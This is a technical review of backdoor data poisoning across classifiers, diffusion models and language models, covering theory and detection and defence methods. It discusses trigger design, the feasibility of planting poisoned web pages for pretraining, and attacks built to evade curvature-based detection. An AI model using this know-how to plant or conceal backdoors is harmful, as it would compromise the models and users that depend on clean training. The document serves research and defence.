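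Planting even a small number of documents may take a lot of work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied attackers who post comments on web pages, and estimated that a poisoned page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training text. At that rate, 250 documents require about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting, while 2,500 documents require 1.9 million pages and 500,000 require 385 million.

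### Does an unused direction explain the constant number?

An unused direction would produce this kind of result. In the nearest-neighbour example, 125 poisoned examples are enough no matter how many clean ones there are, because the clean examples never come close to a triggered input. In a linear model with a summed loss, clean examples do not affect the weight along an unused direction. Pretraining resembles the summed case in that each document contributes its own update, which does not shrink when clean documents are added. A trigger string that almost never occurs in ordinary text is a plausible counterpart of an unused direction.

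But none of these studies measured how much clean text varies along the trigger, so their results are only consistent with this explanation, and some fit it poorly. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the attack success rate slowly fell. The clean examples must therefore have changed weights that the backdoor relied on. In a linear model whose clean data do not vary at all along the trigger, only the penalty could weaken the backdoor during such training. It is less surprising that clean examples weaken the backdoor in a deep network, because clean and triggered inputs share the later layers.

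Hu and colleagues also found that an ordinary-looking trigger worked far better than a rare one. With 0.1% poison, file paths containing the word "anthropic" triggered the command on 92.7% of prompts in their largest model, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. We would expect the opposite if success depended only on how rarely the trigger occurs in clean text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the path was part of the user's request, while the rare string appeared in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. A direct test would put triggers of different frequencies in the same position in the prompt and measure how the required number of poisoned documents changes as the amount of clean text grows.

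## Generative models: unused inputs in diffusion models and language models

A classifier chooses among fixed labels, while a generative model produces something new, such as an image or a translation. Many outputs can be right for the same input, so the model has to learn a distribution of outputs for each input. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 5 extends the guarantee for degenerate data to such models. The attacker can choose any output, from a single offensive word to a photograph.

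### Theorem 5 and its proof

Let f_cl(y | x) be the true probability of output y given input x in the clean data. As before, the attacker adds a trigger η = s·u to a share ρ of the inputs, but also replaces their outputs with draws from any distribution f_bd(y | x) the attacker chooses. By Theorem 5, if all clean inputs have the same coordinate along u, every such attack with s > 0 succeeds in the rate sense.

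For each input, the loss compares the learned probability of every output with the true one and averages the result:

∫ ℓ( f̂(y | x), f(y | x) ) π(dy)

Here π is a fixed distribution that sets how much each output counts.

The proof is shorter than the one for classifiers. Take a clean input x. The trigger moves every input off the hyperplane where the clean data lie, so no triggered input can equal x. In the poisoned mixture, the pair (x, y) therefore has 1−ρ times its clean probability, and so does x itself. The factor cancels:

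f_poi(y | x) = (1−ρ)·P_cl(x, y) / [(1−ρ)·P_cl(x)] = f_cl(y | x)

The attacker's outputs do not appear in this formula, so they cannot affect what a perfect learner does on clean inputs. For a triggered input, ρ cancels in the same way and f_poi equals f_bd. The same two inequalities then follow, and Assumption 3 completes the proof.

Suppose a model learns to draw digits from 10,000 labelled examples. An attacker has poisoned 5% of them, so 500 examples show the attacker's image, and the other 9,500 are split equally among the ten digits. If the poisoned examples have a label that never appears in the clean data, all 950 examples labelled "1" are genuine. If the attacker labels them "1" instead, they make up 500 of the 1,450 examples with that label. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would produce the attacker's image 34% of the time when a user asks for a 1.

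### What the theorem leaves to the learner

Assumption 3 is a stronger assumption for generative models than for classifiers. A classifier only has to learn that triggered inputs have label 0, which is about as simple as a function can be. A generative model may have to learn triggered outputs that are much harder than the clean ones. For example, a model that otherwise draws digits may have to draw a different realistic face each time it sees the trigger. The theorem allows such outputs, but it assumes that the model learns the mixture of digits and faces as fast as it would have learned the digits alone.

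A small risk is also less informative for image models. In a classifier, it limits how often the trigger can fail, but there is no such simple link for images. There are 256^784 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. If π gives them all equal weight and the attacker wants one particular image, a model that never produces it has a loss of at most 2/256^784. The guarantee still holds as n goes to infinity, but at any realistic n this loss cannot distinguish a working backdoor from a failed one, so experimenters look at the outputs.

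### An eleventh digit class for MNIST

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. During training, the learner adds random noise to real images and teaches a network to predict that noise. Wang and colleagues used a version that also takes a class label, so a user can request an image of a 7, for example. In the terms of Theorem 5, the label is the input and the image is the output.

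They trained this model on MNIST with an additional label, "10", which they attached to images of 7s with a square patch in the lower-right corner. Given the label 10, the model generated 7s with the patch. The mean squared error between these images and their targets was below 0.01. For the original ten labels, the error between generated images and clean training images was also below 0.01.

No clean example has the label 10, but changing a label to 10 doesn't exactly match the trigger in the theorem. Suppose the model receives each label as a row of eleven entries, with a 1 for the class and zeros elsewhere. The eleventh entry is zero in all clean data, so it is a degenerate direction. But changing a 3 to a 10 also removes the 1 from the entry for 3, so the change depends on the original label, while η is a fixed vector. The proof still works because it requires only that clean and triggered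 inputs never coincide.

The experiment does not test the theory's most surprising claim, that the trigger can be arbitrarily faint, because a label either is 10 or is not. Learning an eleventh class is the same kind of task as learning the other ten, so we would expect any model of this type to learn it. In practice, an attacker would need some way to enter the label, and a program that offers only the digits 0 to 9 would not accept it.

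The error figures are also hard to interpret. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, two images that differ completely in eight of their 784 pixels have a mean squared error just above 0.01. Two handwritten 7s usually differ by more than that, so the measure suits attacks with one fixed target image better than attacks with a varied class of targets. Leaving out a 2-by-2 patch entirely adds only 4/784, or about 0.005, to the error. A low error alone therefore doesn't prove that the patch is there, although the patch is visible in the published samples.

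### A name that triggers a mistranslation

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a translation model with the word "Brunson" as the trigger. The attack counted as a success if the translation contained a word they had chosen in advance, and it succeeded on more than 96% of the sentences with the trigger. BLEU, a score that measures how closely translations match human ones, fell by only 0.3%.

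They followed a method from *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023), which reports more detailed results. Chen and colleagues replaced "him" or "her" with "Brunson" in a small share of the training sentences and put an offensive word in the translations. They tested the models on sentences altered in the same way and on 1,000 real tweets that mention the name in any position. The table shows the attack success rate for English-to-German translation.

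| Model | ρ | Altered test sentences | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained from scratch | 0.02% | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| Transformer, trained from scratch | 0.2% | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Convolutional network | 0.02% | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional network | 0.2% | 89.4% | 75.6% |
| Transformer, pretrained on clean data | 0.02% | 31.3% | 17.3% |
| Transformer, pretrained on clean data | 0.2% | 76.5% | 84.7% |

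For the transformers, BLEU fell by no more than 0.07 points from about 28. The pretrained model started with clean behavior and mostly kept it when little of the data was poisoned. Theorem 5 does not address this case because it concerns what a learner converges to, not where it starts.

### Words as directions

We can describe a sentence by a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary. If "Brunson" never occurs in clean text, its count is always zero, and inserting it once adds a trigger of size 1 along a degenerate direction. Replacing "him" with "Brunson" also lowers the count of "him" by 1. This combined change is not along a degenerate direction, because the count of "him" varies across clean sentences, but the altered sentence still differs from every clean one in its count of "Brunson". In both cases the attacker must add at least one whole word, so the claim about arbitrarily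 small triggers does not apply here.

Unlike word counts, language models depend on word order. Inserting a word shifts every later word by one place, so the same insertion changes different sentences in different ways. The convolutional network's lower success on tweets may be partly due to the position of the name, since in training it always replaced "him" or "her". But tweets also differ from the test sentences in style.

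Language models also convert each token into an embedding of perhaps a few thousand numbers. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, the vectors of ordinary tokens can already extend in every direction, so an unused token adds no new one. The unused token is still a separate point, so a model can learn to treat it differently, much as it could in principle learn to recognise a brightness of 100.5. A new word may also consist of tokens the model already uses. The translation models split "Brunson" into "Brun" and "son", and "son" also occurs in "Watson". Chen and colleagues used this to design a trigger that covers any word with the same ending, including invented ones such as "cyson".

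Finally, most words that look unused do occur somewhere. Brunson is a real surname, as the tweets show. If a word appears in a share q of clean examples and in all the poisoned ones, the poisoned examples make up

ρ / [ρ + (1−ρ)q]

of the training examples that contain it. With ρ = 0.1%, this gives:

| Clean examples with the word | Poisoned share of all examples with the word |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
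| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

A perfect learner that saw only whether the word was present would produce the attacker's output at these rates. Some real words come close to the first row. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) lists frequencies of 0.000079, 0 and 0.000042 for "petrichor" in chat data. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the word was never used.

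### Rare and common triggers compared

The most controlled comparison comes from *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Theorem 5. They fine-tuned three models to summarise Java functions. The trigger was a line of code that never runs but would print a certain word if it did. They tried 96 words, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training functions, and kept the rest of the line the same. They trained the models separately for each word, poisoning 0.1% of the data.

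Rarer words worked somewhat better as triggers. The correlation between a word's frequency and attack success was −0.22, −0.11 and −0.40 for the three models, so frequency accounted for at most 16% of the variation. The correlation for the second model was not statistically significant, because every word worked on more than 88% of that model's inputs. The researchers also tried six symbols that never occurred in the training data. Of the 18 runs with these symbols, 17 had above-average success, and 16 never produced the attacker's output on a clean input.

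Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that rare words also cause fewer false activations, but only the results for unseen symbols support this. Among the 96 words, the correlation between frequency and false activations was slightly negative in all three models, which means that rarer words tended to cause slightly more of them.

These success rates are much higher than we would expect from the table of poisoned shares for a word found in 1% of clean examples, probably because the model's input includes the whole line. Clean functions may contain the word, but hardly any contain it inside this piece of dead code, so the complete trigger is almost absent from the clean data even if each part of it appears there.

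Other experiments support this explanation. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the example trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which makes a small language model agree with a user's wrong answer. Both words are ordinary, but few people would begin a question with them. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of different lengths on 5,000 ordinary queries. A single trigger word set off the backdoor in 0.8% to 1.2% of them, depending on the model. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% with two words and to 0.1% with five. Attack success rose with the number of words and was always above 94%.

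Clean data can vary in every direction and still leave a combination of inputs unused. Suppose a clean text may contain one of two words once, but never both words. The possible counts are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which vary in every direction. A trigger that uses both words has counts (1, 1). Even a linear rule can detect it by checking whether the two counts add to more than 1.5.

Very common triggers can fail in two ways. First, the model may not learn the backdoor. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) tested three triggers on a model of DNA sequences, and the one that failed ended in ATATAT, the third most frequent six-letter token in the training data. Second, the backdoor may activate unintentionally. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that short, rare strings such as "cf" worked well, but with "here" as the trigger,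 the model often showed the planted behaviour on prompts without it. That attack edits the model's weights directly, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoned data.

### Rare in the training data or rare in use

A word may be common when people use a model but absent from its clean training examples. Theorem 5 concerns only the training data. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) gives an example for text-to-image models. If only the captions of poisoned images contain a phrase such as "4K, high quality", the clean images interfere little with what the model learns about that phrase, even though many users later type it.

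An attacker with enough control can also stop the clean data from varying along a direction. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used everyday words such as "T-shirt" as triggers in models that take both images and text. One version of the attack changed the target of every training example containing the word, so no clean example with it remained. Other versions left some or all of the clean examples in place. Attack success depended strongly on how many clean examples still contained the word. The attacker in Theorem 5 could not do this, because the poisoned examples are chosen at random.

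A more common trigger word can be more useful to an attacker than the rarest one. The attack in *The Model Plants the Trigger* requires the model to write the trigger word in one of its own answers. The researchers chose "dormant" over "petrichor" because a user can easily lead a conversation to dormant volcanoes or bank accounts, while getting the model to write "petrichor" would require suspicious questions.

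Hu and colleagues also tried their rare string, a row of punctuation marks, at a random position in the request instead of in an attached block of text. The success rate was 12.5%, compared with 10.5% in the block, so the attached block does not explain why file paths containing "anthropic" worked far better. Comparing the two triggers may still be weak evidence about frequency, because the paths may be almost as rare in web text as the punctuation. Hu and colleagues call the paths ordinary because they could occur naturally on a user's computer. The attack also worked with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general pattern and not just one string.

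A common trigger has a clear advantage in one setting, distillation, where a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that a teacher's backdoor was more likely to transfer to the student if the trigger's tokens were frequent in the text used for distillation. We should expect this from unused directions, because if the trigger never appears in that text, the teacher's outputs never contain the planted behaviour and the student cannot learn it from them.

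A trigger can use an input that clean data leave unused and still rely on parts of the network that process clean data. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch language when they meet a trigger. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. This limits what Theorem 5 can explain about these models, because the theorem shows that an unused input need not disturb the correct answers on clean data, but not that a network will store the triggered and normal behaviours separately.

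### When the trigger is in the starting noise

The best-known attacks on diffusion models put the trigger in the random noise from which the model starts. In Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, the model produces ordinary images, such as faces, unless the attacker adds a pattern to this noise, in which case it produces one fixed image, such as a cat. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the data was enough for most of the patterns and target images they tried.

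Theorem 5 does not cover this attack. The starting noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, so it has no degenerate direction, and any noise image could have come from either source. The attacker is also stronger than in the theorem. The learner normally generates the noise, so someone who contributes only images cannot put a trigger into it. Chou and colleagues allow the attacker to change the training loss, and *TERD* (2024) notes that the attackers in two later attacks of this kind also have access to the training process.

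These attacks can work because the trigger is large enough, not because of its direction. Adding a trigger of size s moves the centre of the noise by s. If triggered and ordinary noise are equally common, an ideal observer who knows the trigger confuses them with probability Φ(−s/2). A trigger that changes each of p values by a small amount a has size a√p, so a faint pattern can be easy to recognise in a large image.

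| Change per value | 32 × 32 colour image: size | Confused | 256 × 256 colour image: size | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 39% | 4.4 | 1.3% |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 29% | 8.9 | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.3% | 44 | under 0.001% |

For a given image size, noise with a sufficiently small trigger is always almost indistinguishable from ordinary noise, and more training data cannot change this. *DisDet* (2024) found a clear difference between ordinary noise and noise with a published trigger, which is consistent with larger triggers making the two easier to tell apart.

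Another attack, TrojDiff, mixes the trigger with the noise. In the notation used here, the trigger is η = (1−γ)δ, where δ is a chosen pattern, and the noise around it has standard deviation γ instead of 1. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the squared length of ordinary noise averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. With γ = 0.9 and pattern values between −1 and 1, the average falls to about 2,500. The model could therefore use the squared length alone as a second way to recognise noise that contains the trigger.

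In *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) report that TrojDiff works best at intermediate values of γ. When γ is close to 1, the trigger is weak and hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. When γ is small, there is too little randomness, and traces of the trigger can remain in the generated images.

Their own experiments suggest why a diffusion model can learn a noise trigger. They trained small models on noise with hidden patterns from simple number generators, and replaced the images with random values so that real images could not help the models. With independent noise, the lowest possible average prediction error was 0.184. Models trained on patterned noise had errors below 0.184 on new noise from the same generator, but above it on independent noise. A model trained on independent noise did no better when the test noise had patterns. The models trained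 on patterned noise had therefore learned the structure of that noise.

Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions, so two triggers of the same size overlap with it equally, and the theory of low-variance directions gives no reason to expect one to work better than the other. Yet *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) found that some patterns worked much better than others under identical training. The patterns may have differed in size, but the paper's explanation is that some already push a clean model's output closer to the attacker's target. That depends on the network and the target, and a measure of overlap includes neither.

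Theorem 5 could apply to a diffusion model that starts from an image instead of pure noise. In the attacks that *GoodDiffusion* (2026) describes, the attacker adds a fixed pattern to the input image and pairs it with a chosen target image. The training loss is a weighted average over clean and poisoned examples, as in the mixture μ_poi. If all the clean input images had a blank border, a trigger of any strength in that border would meet the theorem's condition on the clean data.

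## What follows for detection and defence

A trigger along a degenerate direction moves poisoned inputs to where clean inputs never occur. This lets a model learn the trigger without conflicting with the clean data, but it should also make the poisoned inputs detectable. How easily a defender can detect them depends on what they know about the clean data.

### The variance that poison adds

Suppose all clean inputs have the same coordinate c along u. After poisoning, the coordinate is c + s with probability ρ and c otherwise. Its mean is c + ρs, so its variance is

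ρ·(1−ρ)²s² + (1−ρ)·ρ²s² = ρ(1−ρ)s²

With ρ = 0.01 and s = 0.1, this is about 0.0001, where the clean data had none.

A defender who knows the hyperplane that contains the clean inputs can identify poisoned examples without measuring the variance, because every example off the hyperplane is poisoned. A poisoned example's displacement from the hyperplane is the trigger s·u, so the defender needs only one such example to find the trigger's direction and size. The defender can then reject any later input with the same displacement.

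Without this knowledge, a variance of 0.0001 is not suspicious, because a pixel with ink in 1% of clean images, at a tenth of full brightness, has the same variance. Some defences could also miss the trigger. Manoj and Blum describe one called spectral signatures, which searches for outliers along directions with high variance, usually among a network's features. Applied to raw inputs, it would start with the directions that vary most, but a faint trigger lies along one that varies little. The labels are more informative, because about 100 of 10,000 examples would have the unusual coordinate and all of them would have label 0. However, a natural feature can also predict a label, so this pattern would not prove that there is a backdoor.

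### Removing the unused directions

The most direct remedy is to replace each input x with its projection onto the hyperplane:

x − (uᵀx − c)·u

This erases the trigger even if the defender applies it only after training, because the trigger never reaches the poisoned model. If clean data have exactly zero variance along the direction, clean inputs do not change.

However, the defender needs trusted data to find the hyperplane, because the poisoned training set also varies along u. If the trusted sample is small, rarely used pixels look constant in it, and the defender deletes too many directions. Photographs have no clear boundary between used and unused directions, so the defender must choose a variance threshold below which to delete them. A higher threshold deletes more directions and loses more information.

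Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, tested a related method that removes the direction to which the trained model is most sensitive. This direction is the leading eigenvector of the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input), along which the loss curves most sharply. They trained a linear softmax classifier on MNIST after adding a small cross to the bottom-right corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and relabelling them as 0. The trigger worked on 79.8% of the test images that both the clean and poisoned models classified correctly. The cross was clearly visible in the leading eigenvector, and subtracting each input's component along it largely disabled the trigger with little loss of clean accuracy.

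The picture of the trigger was less precise for CIFAR-10 and even less precise for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the signal also disappeared at poisoning ratios where the attack still worked.

A defender who has the trigger can look for its effect inside the network. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) averages a layer's features over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, and takes the difference between the two averages as the backdoor direction. For raw inputs and a fixed trigger, this difference is exactly η. In an inner layer, the difference depends on the model, so the defender can recompute it after applying a defence to see how the trigger's effect has changed.

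### Adding noise along unused directions

A defender can also add Gaussian noise with standard deviation t to every training input along u, the direction in which the clean data did not vary. The data then have variance t² along u, so the required trigger size is no longer arbitrarily small.

We can calculate the effect for a learner that knows f_poi exactly and an input whose clean label is certainly 1. If the defender adds noise only in training, the trigger works when

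s > t·√(2·ln((1−ρ)/ρ))

| Poisoning ratio | Smallest trigger that works |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4t |
| 1% | 3.0t |
| 0.1% | 3.7t |

With t = 0.1 and 5% poison, a trigger of size 0.2 always fails and one of size 0.3 always works. The defender can therefore choose t to block every trigger too faint for a person to notice, and rely on inspection to catch the rest. Adding noise at test time as well would blur the boundary between triggers that fail and triggers that work.

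Adding noise along a direction in which the clean data do not vary removes no information about the clean labels. But a defender who does not know these directions has to add noise in every direction, which also obscures the features that the classifier needs.

### Stronger regularisation

For a linear model with squared loss, adding noise of variance t² in every direction has the same average effect as adding t² to the penalty λ in the model of Flynn and colleagues. A larger penalty reduces the weight that a faint trigger can gain, even along a degenerate direction, so the noise does too. If the weights have a hard limit, a training loss that stays above zero can also reveal a faint trigger.

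But a larger penalty does not always make the attack less successful. Granziol and Flynn studied ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus λ|θ|², on Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and labels unrelated to the inputs. The penalty reduces both the trigger's average effect on the score and the random variation between scores, and attack success depends on the ratio of the two.

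For example, take ρ = 0.01, s = 4 and the ratio of dimensions to examples in MNIST, about 0.013. Raising λ from almost zero to 1 lowers the average score of a triggered input from 0.138 to 0.074. The standard deviation falls from 0.120 to 0.060, so attack success rises slightly, from 87.5% to 89.1%. (The published formula makes the average score twice as large because it omits the original labels of the poisoned examples. These figures correct for that, and the direction of the effect is the same either way.)

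Granziol and Flynn saw a similar pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. Reducing weight decay, the usual penalty on a network's weights, sometimes weakened the attack. Lowering the learning rate had a much larger effect. With 0.1% poison, lowering the rate from 0.03 to 0.01 cut attack success from 77.2% to 2.4%, while test accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.9%. With 1% poison, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at both rates.

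### How an effective backdoor can leave little curvature

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, explains why the curvature signal can be weak when the attack is strong. He studies kernel ridge regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The poisoned examples form a tight cluster, and the triggered test input lies at a distance r from it. If the poison changes the score of this input by Δ, the leading part of the curvature there is

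(r²/ℓ⁴)·Δ²

for a Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ. Halving the attack's effect therefore reduces the curvature to a quarter. As the attacker adds poison, the attack can start to work before its curvature rises above that of the clean model.

The factor r² allows an even less visible attack. The values in the table are for ℓ = 1 and a cluster that raises the score at its own centre by 1.

| Distance from the cluster | Change in score | Leading curvature |
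|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The score is highest at the centre of the cluster and barely changes nearby. Granziol calls inputs this close to the cluster near-clones and concludes that the attack is provably undetectable from the spectrum of the Hessian.

That conclusion is too strong because the formula leaves out the second part of the Hessian, which depends on the gap between the model's score and the label used in the loss. If the defender uses the true label of a triggered input, this part does not vanish at the summit. It is negative and equally large in all directions, so it would not identify the trigger's direction.

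The slope must also be large somewhere. If a trigger of size 0.01 changes the score by 1, a smooth model must have a slope of at least 100 at some point between the clean input and the triggered one. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so a faint but effective trigger produces a large slope at every input. A nonlinear model can confine the large slope to a narrow region, and a defender who checks only the clean and triggered inputs may miss it.

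Granziol tested the theory on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer network and an L-shaped trigger. The attack became effective at poisoning ratios too low for the trigger to appear in the leading eigenvector. In one CIFAR-10 run with 0.8% poison, the trigger matched the third eigenvector best, so a defender should check several eigenvectors. A slight warp of the whole image is much harder to see than the L-shaped trigger, but it left a visible grid in the leading eigenvector with 0.1% poison.

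### The cost of making the model less sensitive

Granziol's proposed defence adds a penalty κ on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that small changes in the input are less likely to change the model's answer sharply. For kernel regression, he proves that a larger κ always worsens the fit to the training data, which he calls an unavoidable trade-off between safety and efficacy. A worse fit does not necessarily mean lower accuracy on clean test data, because the training data include the poison, but test accuracy also fell in his experiments.

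With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty acts like a longer length scale. This makes any given distance relatively smaller, so it should leave more room for near-clones, not less as Granziol argues. A better explanation is that the model can no longer separate triggered inputs from clean ones. In the earlier kernel-smoother example, clean examples have 17% of the weight at a triggered input when the trigger is three bandwidths long. Doubling the bandwidth raises their share to 86%.

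The next table gives his results with 2% poison and randomly cropped and flipped training images. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

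The strongest penalty almost stopped the attack after 90 epochs, but the attack became effective again with longer training. This is hard to reconcile with Granziol's claim to have produced networks immune to poisoning. Longer training did slightly improve the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to the attack. At an attack success rate of 82%, for instance, accuracy was 82.3% after 450 epochs and 80.9% after 90.

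### Adversarial training and filtering

Adversarial training also makes a model less sensitive, but only to a chosen set of changes. For each training example, the learner looks for the allowed change that increases the loss most and trains the model to give the original label anyway. If the trigger is an allowed change, a clean input with label 1 must keep that label when the trigger is added. The model cannot also fit a poisoned example that gives the same triggered input label 0.

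Manoj and Blum base a test on this conflict. The robust error is the share of examples on which some allowed change makes the model's answer differ from the given label. They prove that, with enough data, a learner who minimises robust error either obtains a model that resists the backdoor or finds an error high enough to justify rejecting the training set. The learner must know a set of allowed changes that includes the trigger, and none of these changes may alter an input's true label. They also assume that the learner can find the minimum, which may be computationally infeasible.

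They tried the method on MNIST with a faint X in the top-left corner. The adversarially trained network had to resist changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results when the target label was 0:

| Poisoned share | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Robust training error, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
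|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

Adversarial training stopped the backdoor almost completely, even though a signal in the corner was easy for the network to learn. It is less convincing as a detector at low poisoning ratios, because a robust training error of 13% is suspicious only if the learner knows that clean data would give about 9%. Measuring robust error after normal training would not detect the poison, because the normally trained network had a robust error of 100% even without it.

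Manoj and Blum also compare two tasks: filtering, which means removing enough poison to make adversarial training safe, and robust generalisation, which means learning a model that resists all allowed triggers. A solution to filtering gives a solution to robust generalisation, because the learner can train on what remains. For the other direction, they give a procedure:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
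2. Train a robust model on each half.
3. Use each model to classify the other half, and delete every example whose label it disputes.

If 500 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and each robust model is wrong 2% of the time, the procedure deletes about 490 poisoned examples and 190 clean ones. The equivalence is only approximate, because a robust learner used for detection must tolerate twice the share of poison in the original set. It still means that any method for learning a robust model from poisoned data can also be used to find the poison, if the set of possible triggers is known.

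### When a trigger looks like a natural feature

All of these methods assume something about the clean data or the trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is unavoidable. They pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images tended to classify images with hats as cats. The data set alone doesn't show whether an attacker added the hats or the cats were wearing them when photographed. Some triggers also exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unmodified ImageNet photograph can make a model classify it as "tennis ball".

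Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender needs structural knowledge of the data, so their argument does not rule out detection when the defender knows how the data arose. A degenerate direction provides that knowledge if the encoding guarantees it, as in the Connect-4 data, but not if a column merely happens to be constant in a sample.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. For each attack, they estimated this by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then searched for a group of examples that strongly supported one another's labels, removed the 10% of training examples with the highest scores (20% in one case), and retrained.

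The experiments covered eight attacks, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. Before the defence, the model gave the true label for between 11% and 76% of triggered images. The defence raised this to between 83% and 85%, and lowered clean accuracy by about one to three percentage points. Against the first attack, spectral signatures raised accuracy on triggered images only from 20% to 31%.

One attack with 5% poison initially violated the assumption. Models were trained on half the training set, which already contained so many triggered examples that one more made no difference, so the trigger's estimated strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead solved this. The strongest feature may also be a natural one, in which case the method would remove useful data.

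Detection is even harder if the attacker controls training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that can only be used with a secret key. Kaneko's result on reconstructing triggers does not cover such an attacker.

### Certified bounds

A certificate guarantees that a particular prediction would stay the same under every attack within stated limits, so the defender doesn't need to find the poison. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), the limits cover how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far they can move each one, whether they can change labels, and how large the trigger can be at test time.

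Their method trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training data with random noise added, and predicts the label with the most votes. It uses an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how much an attack can change the distribution of noisy samples, and therefore how many votes it can change. If the winning label's lead is too large for those changes to overturn, the method certifies the prediction.

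A simplified calculation with one such measure, total variation distance, shows how sampling limits the attack. Suppose an attacker alters 200 of 10,000 examples by a distance of 1 and later uses a trigger of length 1. The noise has standard deviation 2 in every coordinate. If each model draws 100 examples, it receives two altered ones on average, and the attack can change any label's share of the vote by at most 0.32. With two labels, a prediction that wins at least 83% of the vote is then safe. If each model trained on all 10,000 examples, the bound would be 0.9996, which certifies almost nothing. Rose and Oprea use tighter measures, so they can certify predictions with less noise.

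Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with such a guarantee. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, Rose and Oprea report a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% was poisoned. The new guarantee requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and the noise lowers accuracy.

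The 45% figure applies to an attacker whose trigger has a length of at most 1 and who, unlike the attacker of Wang and colleagues, leaves the labels unchanged. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a single white pixel is within this limit, but a white 2-by-2 patch has length 2 and exceeds it. A score of 45% is also low for a task with two classes. A model that ignored its training data and labelled every image "1" would be immune to any poisoning and right about half the time.
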